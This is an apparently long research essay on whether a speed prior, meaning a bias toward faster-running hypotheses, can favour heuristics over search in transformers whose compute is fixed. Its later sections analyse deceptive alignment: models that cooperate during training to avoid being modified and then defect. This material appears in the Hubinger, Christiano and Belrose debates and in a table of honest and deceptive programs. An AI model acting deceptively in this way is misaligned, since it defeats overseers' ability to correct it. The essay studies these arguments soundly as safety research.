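# What a speed prior can mean for neural networks that use fixed compute

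## What a speed prior is, and why a transformer's running time is fixed

A speed prior gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to compute. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data in terms of the programs that could have produced them. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed it as a computable alternative to an older scheme that depends on a program's length but not its running time.

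Writers on AI safety have since used the term for the conjecture that training a neural network tends to produce quick rules of thumb rather than slow, deliberate search. But a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length, whatever its weights. A rule of thumb and a search would therefore take the same time to run on such a network, so it's unclear what a bias towards speed would mean.

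### Length plus the logarithm of time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed universal computer. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction that also uses program length. It gives each program p, of length |p| bits, the weight $2^{-|p|}$, which is the chance of producing p by flipping a fair coin for every bit. The weight of x is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. To predict the next bit, one compares the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1.

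In theory this predicts extremely well, but nobody can run it. Confirming the shortest program for x requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running, and no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish. The ranking also ignores running time. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) notes that a very short program that runs for a million years before it answers isn't much use, yet its Kolmogorov score is the same as if it had taken a second.

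Leonid Levin's remedy was to add running time to the score:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p, x) \,\}$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, and the minimum is taken over all programs that print x. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) presents a cruder measure alongside Levin's, which fixes a limit of t steps in advance and counts only program length. Kt adds one bit for every doubling of the running time, while the cruder measure ignores running time as long as the program finishes within the limit.

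Suppose two programs print the same x. One is 20 bits long and takes $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion. The other is 35 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps, or 1,024. Their scores are 20 + 30 = 50 and 35 + 10 = 45, so the longer, faster program has the better (lower) score. If only length counted, the shorter program would be better by 15 bits.

A speed prior penalizes the logarithm of running time, so the penalty grows slowly. The 20-bit program takes about a million times as many steps as its competitor but scores only five bits worse. A program 1,000 times slower than another of the same length scores about 10 bits worse, the same penalty it would get for being 10 bits longer. If the slower program predicts each symbol better by a hundredth of a bit, it closes that gap after 1,000 symbols. The time term therefore matters most between hypotheses that fit the data about equally well.

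Counting each doubling of running time as one bit of program length is also a choice. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* treats the measures of Kolmogorov and Levin as two members of a continuum in which the relative weights of length and log running time can vary. The same formalism can include other quantities, such as a program's peak memory use. This flexibility is useful when the hypotheses are neural networks, because they may not differ in running time.

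### Schmidhuber's prior

Kt gives each string a score, but prediction requires probabilities. Schmidhuber derived them from an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of length at most i runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. The next phase restarts these programs from the beginning and runs each for twice as many steps.

Shorter programs therefore get more steps. In phase 45, the 20-bit program from the example gets $2^{25}$ steps, a thirty-second of what it needs, while the 35-bit program gets exactly the $2^{10}$ steps it needs and prints x. The 20-bit program doesn't finish until phase 50. In general, a program finishes by phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. This also makes Kt computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because we can run the phases in order and stop when x appears. However, the first 45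 phases take about 3 quadrillion steps in total to find a program that runs for 1,024 steps.

The prior itself is a sum over phases:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The arrow with the subscript i marks the programs whose output starts with x in phase i, and each contributes its coin-flip weight $2^{-|p|}$. Each phase uses roughly twice the time of the one before, so the factor $2^{-i}$ gives it half the weight.

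In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) motivated the speed prior by supposing that some computational process generates everything we observe. Such a process presumably has limited resources, so he postulated that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. He used the prior to make predictions about the future of the universe.

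Fourteen years passed between the original proposal and the first general results on how well such a prior predicts. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, began by rewriting Schmidhuber's formula. Up to a constant factor, a program's contribution to S(x) is $2^{-2|p|}/t$. Length counts twice: once through the coin flips, and once more because a longer program gets fewer steps in each phase and so has to wait for a later one. They proposed a variant that counts it once:

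$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p, x)}$$

The difference is large enough to reverse the worked example. Up to constant factors, the weights of the two programs are as follows.

| Program | Solomonoff's prior | Schmidhuber's S | The variant $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, $2^{30}$ steps | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-70}$ | $2^{-50}$ |
| 35 bits, $2^{10}$ steps | $2^{-35}$ | $2^{-80}$ | $2^{-45}$ |

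$S_{Kt}$ gives the fast program 32 times the weight of the slow one, whereas Schmidhuber's own formula gives the slow program about 1,000 times the weight of the fast one. Anyone who uses a speed prior to argue that fast programs outweigh short ones therefore has to say which speed prior they mean and how much the two programs differ in length and running time.

Under both formulas, programs much slower than the fastest one contribute a vanishing share of the sum as a string grows. Schmidhuber showed this for S, and Filan and colleagues showed it for $S_{Kt}$. For example, suppose a 20-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to print the first n symbols of a sequence, and a 35-bit program takes n steps. Under $S_{Kt}$, the ratio of the slow program's weight to the fast program's is $2^{15}/n$. The slow program has more weight until the sequence reaches 32,768 symbols, and its relative weight keeps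 shrinking after that. Under S, which counts program length twice, the crossover comes at about a billion symbols.

### What the priors can predict, and what they cost

Filan and colleagues' main theorem on prediction covers sequences from a random source whose probabilities some program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the string). Over n symbols, the expected loss of a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$. If the source is deterministic, the predictor makes about log n errors. A predictor based on Schmidhuber's prior also makes about log n errors on deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. For random sources, the proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior because it penalizes program length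 twice, and Filan and colleagues suspect that the result is false in that case.

Approximating S takes time exponential in the length of the string, and approximating $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time with the paper's method. Neither can be approximated in polynomial time, which can be proved by contradiction. If an algorithm could approximate either prior in polynomial time, we could use it to build a sequence that always continues with whichever bit the algorithm rates as less likely. That sequence would itself be computable in polynomial time, so by the prediction theorem the algorithm should make only a logarithmic number of errors on it. But by construction it errs at every step, which is a contradiction. On sequences that are computable in polynomial time, S is also computable in polynomial time, and the bound for $S_{Kt}$ falls to exponential.

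More recently, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) showed that a broad form of sequence prediction is feasible in randomized polynomial time, assuming there is an efficient way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. The paper does not prove this assumption.

None of these theorems is about neural networks, but Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that researchers regularly cite Solomonoff's theory as a possible part of the explanation for why deep learning works. A speed prior is a natural next step, since real computers have limited time. In the theory, however, each hypothesis is a program that runs for as long as it needs, and some need far longer than others. Training a network selects weights for a single program, whose loops run the same number of times whatever the weights are.

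### What a transformer computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward part). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it compares its vector with those of the earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream. After the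 last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities for the next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

The numbers in the matrices are the weights, or parameters. They start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them. The training program runs the network on some text, measures the loss (how poorly the network predicted the actual next tokens), computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. Most recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each update. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists a weight decay of 0.1 over 25,000 updates for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The loss depends on predictions and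 weight decay depends on the size of the weights, so neither takes running time into account.

It couldn't usefully appear there, because it doesn't change. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a count of the operations in a forward pass that is still in general use. Per token, it is roughly

$$2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d_{\text{model}}$$

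N is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors, $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the number of tokens in the context, and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream. N is multiplied by 2 because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

The other term is the compute used by attention, which grows with the context because each token attends to more predecessors. *AgentTTS* (2025) writes the same total for a single token with t tokens before it as 2M + 4LDt, where M is again the parameter count, L the number of layers and D the width. The two expressions agree on average, because the average token in a full context of n tokens has n/2 tokens before it. Everything outside attention uses the same compute per token at any context length, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) counts it the same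 way.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

Llama 3.1 70B is a convenient example because Meta published its dimensions. Although the model is old, its instruction-tuned version still heads the list of models with 50 to 100 billion parameters in *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models. The model is also dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 80 layers, a width of 8,192, and 64 attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel. A table in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the size of each head as 128 numbers. The heads' combined size is therefore 64 × 128 = 8,192, which equals the width, so the width is also the right figure for the attention term.

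A model with 70 billion parameters does two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations per token. Attention adds 4 × 80 × 8,192, or about 2.6 million, operations for every earlier token. That comes to 2.6 billion operations, or about 2% more, with 1,000 earlier tokens, and 26 billion with 10,000. Attention takes as many operations as the weights only when there are around 53,000 earlier tokens.

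One prompt of exactly 1,000 tokens might contain a shopping list and a request to repeat the first item, while another of the same length describes a difficult chess position and asks for the best move. The model performs about 141 trillion operations to process either prompt and produce the first token of its answer. An untrained copy of the model with random weights would perform the same number, because a standard matrix multiplication carries out every multiplication whatever the numbers are, including zeros.

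Published formulas for a transformer's compute have no term for what the input says. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the compute per token in a forward pass as a function of the model and the context length. The number of layers is also constant, so the number of layer-by-layer steps doesn't grow even when the input gets longer, as *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) points out.

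A network of this sort is a fixed-compute network, in which the number of operations in one forward pass depends on the architecture and the length of the input, not on the weights or on how hard the input is. The time in seconds still varies with the hardware and how many other users it is serving. A model that writes more tokens before it answers also does more arithmetic in total. According to *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), going from 2,048 to 4,096 positions doubles the work done token by token and roughly quadruples the work of full attention. Mixture-of-experts models use different parameters for different tokens, but the number used can still be constant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, activates 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, according to *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026).

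Of the two complexity measures, a fixed-compute network resembles the one with a fixed limit on steps. Every computation that fits within the limit takes the same number of operations, and one that doesn't fit is impossible in a single pass, even if a short program could express it. The operation count has no direct counterpart to Levin's gradual penalty, which adds one bit each time the running time doubles.

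### Search, heuristics and inductive bias

The conjecture about training uses three more terms. Search is computation that generates several candidate actions or answers, evaluates them and selects one. A chess program is searching when it lists the legal moves, scores the position after each one and plays the move with the highest score. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the input to an output without comparing candidates, such as "if the opponent has just taken a piece and you can take back, do so". The two can be hard to tell apart because a searching program usually needs heuristics to score its candidates, but only search compares candidates.

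Inductive bias is a training process's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Many settings of the weights give the same predictions on every training example but different predictions on other inputs. Which setting training reaches depends on the architecture, the starting point, the details of gradient descent and additions such as weight decay. Between two settings with identical predictions, for example, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights. A speed prior would be a similar bias, but it would favour less computation time instead of smaller weights.

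Suppose training a 70-billion-parameter transformer could produce either of two versions with equal loss. The weights of one carry out a small search over chess moves, while those of the other hold a large collection of rules for recognizing good moves. Both versions do the same number of operations per token, 140 billion plus those for attention, so the operation count cannot make training favor the rules.

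## The argument that training favors heuristics over search

Much of the case that training favors heuristics comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Hubinger and colleagues asked when a trained model would itself carry out a search. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer because training is an optimization process and has produced a second one inside the model.

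In their account, training can find good actions in advance by tuning heuristics for the model to apply, or the model can search for them when it runs. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules, so training can make search unnecessary. Chess has too many positions for that, and the best chess programs at the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search.

A toy model in the paper makes the trade-off explicit. An environment has N kinds of situation, and each requires a completely different policy. Optimization comes in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a model that can do x bits of search in any situation, and it divides the rest among the N situations. The best amount of search is then

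$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

A bit of search helps in all N situations, whereas a bit of tuning helps in only one. Suppose f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, which gives x* = N/2. With 10 situations, the model does 5 bits of search and gets 997.5 bits of tuning per situation. With 150 situations, it does 75 bits of search and gets only about 29 bits of tuning per situation.

Running time doesn't appear in this formula. The only penalty on search is f(x), which falls on training, although according to a footnote the model's computing power limits x. If we also penalize the model by λ bits for each bit of search it does, the optimum in the example falls to (1 − λ)N/2, so λ = 1/2 halves the amount of search. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this kind of effect, expecting a time penalty to push training to work out heuristics in advance. They expected a penalty on description length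 to do the opposite, because a search procedure can be a compact substitute for a large policy. For example, a program that can solve any maze takes fewer bits than a list of every turn in one long maze.

They then conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they labeled this speculative. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

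The paper says only that training "could" penalize time and doesn't show that real training does, whereas it predicts that almost every training process will have a bias toward simplicity. The closest thing to a time penalty that it identifies in an ordinary network is a deadline, since all computation has to end when the model produces its output. Like any fixed limit on steps, this deadline doesn't favor faster searches over slower ones that also finish in time.

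In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) argued that this deadline favors heuristics. He described training as adjusting a computation to give the best approximate answer within a budget of at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search would use compute and memory that a better policy could have used. Search can be described compactly, but he thought this wouldn't make up for the compute and memory it uses, because gradient descent selects only weakly, if at all, for short descriptions.

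### Three premises and three tests

Written out as a deduction, the claim that a speed prior makes training favor heuristics needs three premises:

1. Among solutions with equal loss, training prefers the cheaper one.
2. Search costs more than heuristics that perform equally well.
3. The cost in premise 1 is the same quantity as the cost in premise 2.

The third premise is easy to miss because the word "cost" seems to cover it. Weight decay biases training toward small weights, so premise 1 is plausible if "cost" means the size of the weights. Premise 2 is plausible if "cost" means steps, since a search usually takes more steps than a rule on an ordinary computer. We can't infer from these two facts which solution training will produce, because the search might have the smaller weights.

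The argument also depends on search and heuristics reaching equal loss. Training can favor search despite its extra compute if search predicts better than the available heuristics, and it would favor heuristics even without a speed prior if search predicts worse. Vendrov's argument is largely of the second kind, since in it search performs worse because it leaves less room for a good policy. Even at equal loss, premise 1 describes only one of several biases, and a stronger bias toward short descriptions could still lead training to favor search.

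For any proposed meaning of cost, let C(θ) be the cost of running a given architecture with weights θ on a given set of inputs, and let L(θ) be the loss. The premises then become three tests.

- Variation: does C differ between settings of the weights? There must be settings θ and θ′ of the same architecture for which C(θ) ≠ C(θ′) on the same inputs.
- Pressure: does training lower C at equal loss? Between settings with the same L, training must tend to end at the one with the lower C. A cost that falls only because the loss is falling doesn't pass.
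- Discrimination: does search need more of C than heuristics that perform equally well? If θ₁ carries out a search, θ₂ applies heuristics and L(θ₁) = L(θ₂), then C(θ₁) must be greater than C(θ₂).

Premise 3 holds when a single C passes both the pressure test and the discrimination test. The number of operations in a forward pass is fixed, so it fails the variation test and can't pass the other two. Vendrov made much the same point in a comment under his post, saying that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed and instead selects for a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). That norm passes the variation test, and weight decay supplies the pressure. But nothing in these arguments suggests that a search needs larger weights than a collection of rules, so it's still open whether the norm passes the discrimination test. The same three tests apply to every other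 reading of "speed".

The answer to the discrimination test also depends on what counts as search. One commenter on Vendrov's post wanted the word to cover any general-purpose problem-solving method, including methods that rarely compare complete solutions. Vendrov objected that this would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations directly without trying any candidates. Under the narrower definition, a search must generate and evaluate candidates, and the computation this requires is the main reason premise 2 is plausible.

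### Rival measures of speed

Writers define C differently. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger (2022) uses "the speed prior" for a whole class of priors. Some penalize a circuit's size, its depth or a combination of the two. Others penalize a combination of a program's length and the average or maximum number of steps it takes on a Turing machine (the standard idealized computer).

These measures can rank two solutions in opposite orders. Suppose a circuit that scores one chess move has 1,000 gates and a depth of 20. A search over 16 moves can run 16 copies of it side by side, using 16,000 gates, and then find the best score in four rounds of pairwise comparison. If each round adds five levels, the search has a depth of 40. Now suppose a set of rules picks an equally good move with 5,000 gates at a depth of 50. The search is shallower than the rules but larger, and it takes more than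 three times as many steps on a machine that evaluates one gate at a time.

Lookup tables are an extreme case. A table with a million entries needs about a million selectors but only 20 levels, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. The table is very large but very shallow, so a strong enough penalty on depth alone leads to a table that memorizes the training data.

One of Hubinger's own arguments against speed priors depends on using a network's size to measure its speed. In double descent, test error peaks when a network is only just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data is the one at the peak, and it generalizes badly. A commenter replied that these experiments vary width, while networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Hubinger had already granted that the problem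 doesn't seem to arise for depth, since networks with very different width-to-depth ratios can perform equally well.

Both sides of this exchange compare networks of different shapes, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of one network whose shape a developer has already chosen. A developer may well prefer small or shallow networks because they're cheaper to run, but that preference isn't evidence for the pressure test.

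### Deceptive models and their extra reasoning

Much of the interest in speed priors comes from the hope that they would rule out deceptive models. A deceptively aligned model, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, has its own objective but behaves in the way training rewards, because training would otherwise change that objective. Once the threat of modification has passed, the model may stop behaving that way.

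Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain such a system, which he called a daemon. He suspected that it couldn't, because if part of the circuit reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and assume the conclusion. He couldn't prove this by constructing the smaller circuit, because the daemon might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find what to remove. He also didn't think the question was very important in itself, since almost all realistic training has a strong simplicity bias.

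*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from 2022, explains the argument with three short programs. Its author assumes that when two solutions perform equally well, training usually produces the one that its biases favor.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A proxy for the training objective | The best action |
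| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible objective | Why it should cooperate, what training rewards, and the best action |
| Fast deceptive | Both objectives and a test for being outside training | The result of the test and the best action |

The "honest" program may still be unsafe, since the proxy may lead to bad behavior outside training. The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so any prior that mixes speed and simplicity favors the honest one. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so the result depends on how the prior weighs length against time. The author frames this as whether storing a fact is penalized more than rederiving it on every run.

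The author guesses that storing a fact takes fewer resources than rederiving it by search, because search means considering wrong candidates along the way. The author cites chess programs, where it takes an exponential increase in computing power to make up for a few years of improvement in heuristics. This suggests that good heuristics save a lot of time, but it doesn't show how many bits a unit of time is worth, and the author admits that the intuition is vague.

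The argument needs a much larger penalty for running time than the original speed priors impose. Even if the deceptive program runs 1,000 times slower than the honest one, Levin's Kt adds only about 10 bits to its score, so the honest program wins only if it is less than 10 bits longer. Schmidhuber's formula counts length twice, which lowers that limit to five bits. A usable description of what people want from an AI system would surely take more bits than either limit allows.

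Commenters also questioned how much time honesty saves. One argued that working out what the environment rewards is mostly part of doing the task well. The author answered with the example of a customer-service chatbot. An honest model and a model whose goal is to make paperclips both have to work out that customers like courtesy, but the second must first work out that pleasing customers will serve its goal. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger adds that a model with memory could do this reasoning once and save the conclusion, after which it would only have to look it up.

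This argument favors honest search over deceptive search, not heuristics over search, because all three programs in the table search for their actions. But it needs the corresponding premises. Training has to prefer whichever of two equally good solutions uses less of some resource, and deceptive search has to use more of that same resource than honest search. A fixed-compute network performs the same number of operations whether or not it reasons about training.

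The anonymous author concedes that networks run for a fixed number of layers, which gradient descent doesn't normally change, and attributes the speed prior to developers' decisions instead. Developers would let the model run only a few times per action, train it, and allow more runs only if it performs badly. This procedure limits run time. If only the honest program fits within the limit, training can't produce the simple deceptive one. If both fit, the limit favors neither, and by the author's own comparison the deceptive program is simpler.

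A time penalty that did make search less likely could have another drawback. Where search still arose, the penalty could favor models that pursue a proxy for the intended objective, because storing a proxy saves the model from working out what serves that objective. Hubinger and colleagues called this a "double-edged sword". They compare it with evolution, which gave humans a dislike of pain rather than a concern for spreading their genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realize that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

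### The smallest circuit may itself be a search

Hubinger took up Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) and argued that a penalty on computation can't guarantee safety. The smallest circuit that handles a wide range of problems like "classify this image, given this set of labeled examples" might train a model on the examples and then run it. That training would be a search over models, and looking for the fastest model isn't the quickest way to find one that works. Hubinger expects such a search to settle on models that are easy to find, which are probably simple, and he argues that simple models may well be deceptive.

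His proof combines a set of tasks into a single task. Suppose the smallest circuit that reaches some average performance on the set works by finding a model and running it, and that the model it finds for one of the tasks is deceptive. The combined task draws one of the original tasks at random and stays with it. Performance on the combined task is therefore the average over the originals, so the same circuit is also the smallest that reaches that performance on the combined task, and it behaves deceptively on some of that task's inputs.

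The starting assumption matters more to the claim about heuristics than the deception does. If the smallest circuit for a varied enough task is a search, then premise 2, read as a claim about circuit size, is false for that task. Pressure toward small circuits would then produce search.

A commenter doubted the assumption. Humans use machine learning because they can't directly write a program that recognizes images, but such a program would be faster if they could find it. The pressure that removes needless reasoning about deception should also replace a search with its result. With several tasks, the program could identify the current one and run the policy stored for it.

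Hubinger replied that stored answers take up gates. A learning algorithm stays the same size no matter how many problems it solves, whereas a table needs a new entry for each one. If an entry takes 100 gates and the learning algorithm takes 10 million, the table is larger once there are more than 100,000 problems. As another example, he said he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table would fail with infinitely many inputs but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics. Neither had a proof, and the right answer probably varies with the task.

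Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception, so its steps would still be valid if "deceptive" were replaced with any other description of behavior. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, then so can the smallest circuit for a single task, but it doesn't show that either ever is. Hubinger accepted that the proof was more general than he had presented it, and said he had included search to give a plausible reason why its assumptions might hold.

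Vendrov rejects the assumption for current tasks and architectures, where he thinks search is not the most efficient solution. He describes Hubinger's analysis as a worst case and his own as the typical one. But he makes an exception for environments with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomized mazes. There, search would be as efficient as heuristics or nearly so, and he expects a bias toward simplicity to settle the choice in favor of search.

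## The network's runtime and the runtime of the algorithm it implements

On a fixed-compute network, a speed prior that counts operations has no effect at all. Let π(θ) be the probability that all other biases together give to the weights θ, and let T(θ) be the number of operations in a forward pass with those weights. Dividing by running time, as $S_{Kt}$ does, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives

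$$P(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)/T(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(\theta')/T(\theta')}$$

T(θ) is the same number T for every setting of the weights, so the factor 1/T in the numerator cancels with the 1/T in every term of the denominator, leaving P(θ) = π(θ). If π makes a searching version of Llama 3.1 70B twice as probable as a rule-based version, dividing both probabilities by 141 trillion operations leaves the odds at two to one. A steeper penalty, such as dividing by T squared, also cancels.

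Levin's score gives the same result. If each weight takes 16 bits, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 1.12 trillion bits, and the base-2 logarithm of 141 trillion is about 47. Every setting of the weights therefore gets the same score, 1.12 trillion plus about 47, plus a constant for the code that runs the network.

This applies to one forward pass of one architecture. Within that pass, a speed prior can affect the choice between rules and search only if it penalizes the runtime of something other than the network's arithmetic.

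### Belrose and Hubinger on fixed-size algorithms

Hubinger debated this point with Nora Belrose in the comments under Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). The post disputes the argument that training will probably produce a model that schemes, because many different goals would lead a model to scheme and few would lead it to behave well without deception. Scheming here is roughly what earlier sections called deceptive alignment.

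Belrose and Pope answered with a parody that applies the same reasoning to networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions, and one experiment trained a network on 992 of them. Such networks generalize, but the reasoning predicts that they will fail on new questions, because nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong almost everywhere else.

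Hubinger replied that the parody should instead count programs, including all the ways of filling in the bits that a program leaves unused, and that a short program leaves more bits unused. His comment under the post gives a simple formulation in which a model consists of a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and only the objective differs between honest and deceptive models. The simplest honest objective takes *a* bits. Any long-term objective is enough for deception, and specifying one takes *l* bits to say that it is long-term, plus *b* more to say which one it is.

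Suppose a = 30, l = 20 and b = 15. The simplest deceptive objective takes 35 bits, so it has 1/32 the weight of the honest one. But all the long-term objectives together have a weight of $2^{-20}$, which is 1,024 times the honest objective's $2^{-30}$, so deception is more likely under these assumptions.

This formulation doesn't include running time, and both models contain a search, so we can't use it to determine whether a speed prior applies to neural networks or whether training favors heuristics.

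Belrose argued that priors over programs or circuits of varying size, including speed priors, don't apply to deep learning, because it only adjusts the parameters of a circuit with "fixed structure, size, and runtime". Hubinger said that restricting the formalism to fixed-size algorithms was "trivially easy" and that he usually did so. Belrose asked for an example, and he doesn't appear to have given one. Elsewhere in the thread, he said he usually prefers priors that cap total computation, so that only finitely many programs remain.

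Hubinger is right that a preference for short programs can survive when every hypothesis has the same size. Suppose all strings of exactly 50 bits get equal weight, and each is run as a program for at most $2^{30}$ steps. A 20-bit program leaves 30 bits free, so $2^{30}$ of the strings implement it. A 35-bit program leaves 15 free, so only $2^{15}$ do. The shorter program therefore gets 32,768 times as much weight, the same ratio as under Solomonoff's prior.

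Among programs that finish within the limit, the preference for fast ones disappears. Suppose the 20-bit program takes $2^{30}$ steps and the 35-bit program takes $2^{10}$, as in the example that compared the original speed priors. Both finish within the limit, and the number of free bits doesn't depend on when a program finishes, so the slow program keeps its whole advantage from being shorter. Lowering the limit to $2^{29}$ steps removes the slow program entirely, and no limit in between only reduces its advantage.

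Circuits behave differently because each gate runs once, so the number of gates is also the number of operations. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* treats the fastest program as the smallest circuit. A large circuit of fixed size can contain a smaller one and leave its other gates free. Counting the free gates could then favor algorithms that do less work.

Belrose's objection is therefore correct about the arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward algorithms that use less of the network. In her own post, she and Pope argued that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, and that scheming needs long chains of reasoning that would be hard to fit into a shallow network. That argument makes sense only if some settings of the weights use longer chains than others, even though the number of layers is fixed.

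### Arithmetic, function and algorithm

"What the network computes" can mean three things. The arithmetic is the multiplications and additions the hardware carries out. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs. The implemented algorithm is the procedure we can describe the arithmetic as carrying out.

The network's arithmetic takes the same time for all weights, and the function it computes has no running time, since a function only pairs each input with an output. Of the three, only the algorithm it implements could have a running time that depends on the weights.

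Much of the evidence about what training favors concerns the functions that networks compute. Belrose pointed to the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of the functions that a very wide network computes when its weights are random. Under weak assumptions, it favors functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, and she thought this counted against scheming. Carlsmith's report on scheming mentions work by Mingard suggesting that random weights tend to give simple functions. Neither result can show whether training favors heuristics over a search that produces identical outputs, because the two compute the same function.

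Hubinger also thought that we should count algorithms rather than functions. Belrose doubted that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network implements. If there isn't, the running time of the implemented algorithm has no definite value either.

One way to measure the algorithm's runtime is to rewrite the network as an ordinary program. Carlsmith describes Hubinger's notion of simplicity similarly, as the length of the code we would get if we rewrote what the network does in a language such as Python. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* defines speed as the number of steps the network would take on an average input if we turned it into a Turing machine.

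The result depends on the machine. Carlsmith notes that changing the language or machine changes a program's minimum length by at most a constant, though he isn't sure the constant is always harmless. Running time can change by a factor that grows with the input. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same in both directions, because it has to keep moving back and forth, while a machine with two tapes needs on the order of n. For 1,024 symbols that is roughly $2^{20}$ steps against $2^{10}$, a difference of 10 bits in Levin's score.

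Carlsmith prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by how many parameters the network uses to implement it, which avoids the rewriting. The corresponding measure of time would be how many layers the network uses to implement it.

### Three steps or twelve?

Consider a 12-layer network that finds the largest of eight numbers. To keep the example simple, suppose that the residual stream at one position holds all eight numbers in separate slots, and ignore the rescaling that real transformers apply between layers. An MLP can compare two numbers with the formula

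$$\max(a, b) = a + \max(0,\, b - a)$$

The second term is a standard nonlinear function applied to b − a. The layer adds it to the slot that holds a, and that slot then holds the larger number.

Suppose a 12-layer network has to find the largest of 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 7 and 4. The first layer compares them in pairs and keeps the larger of each, leaving 8, 5, 9 and 7. The second layer keeps 8 and 9, and the third keeps 9. Layers 4 to 12 add zero, so the 9 reaches the final matrix unchanged. A search that has scored eight candidates could pick the best one in the same way.

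With different weights, the same network could keep a running maximum instead. The first layer would compare 3 with 8, the second would compare the larger of the two with 5, and so on.

| | Pairwise rounds | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that run | 12 | 12 |
| Output | Largest of the eight | Largest of the eight |
| Comparisons | 7 | 7 |
| Layers until the answer is present | 3 | 7 |

The two settings use the same arithmetic and compute the same function, but one produces the answer sooner. The step counts that seem natural, three for the pairwise algorithm and twelve for the network, depend on two choices.

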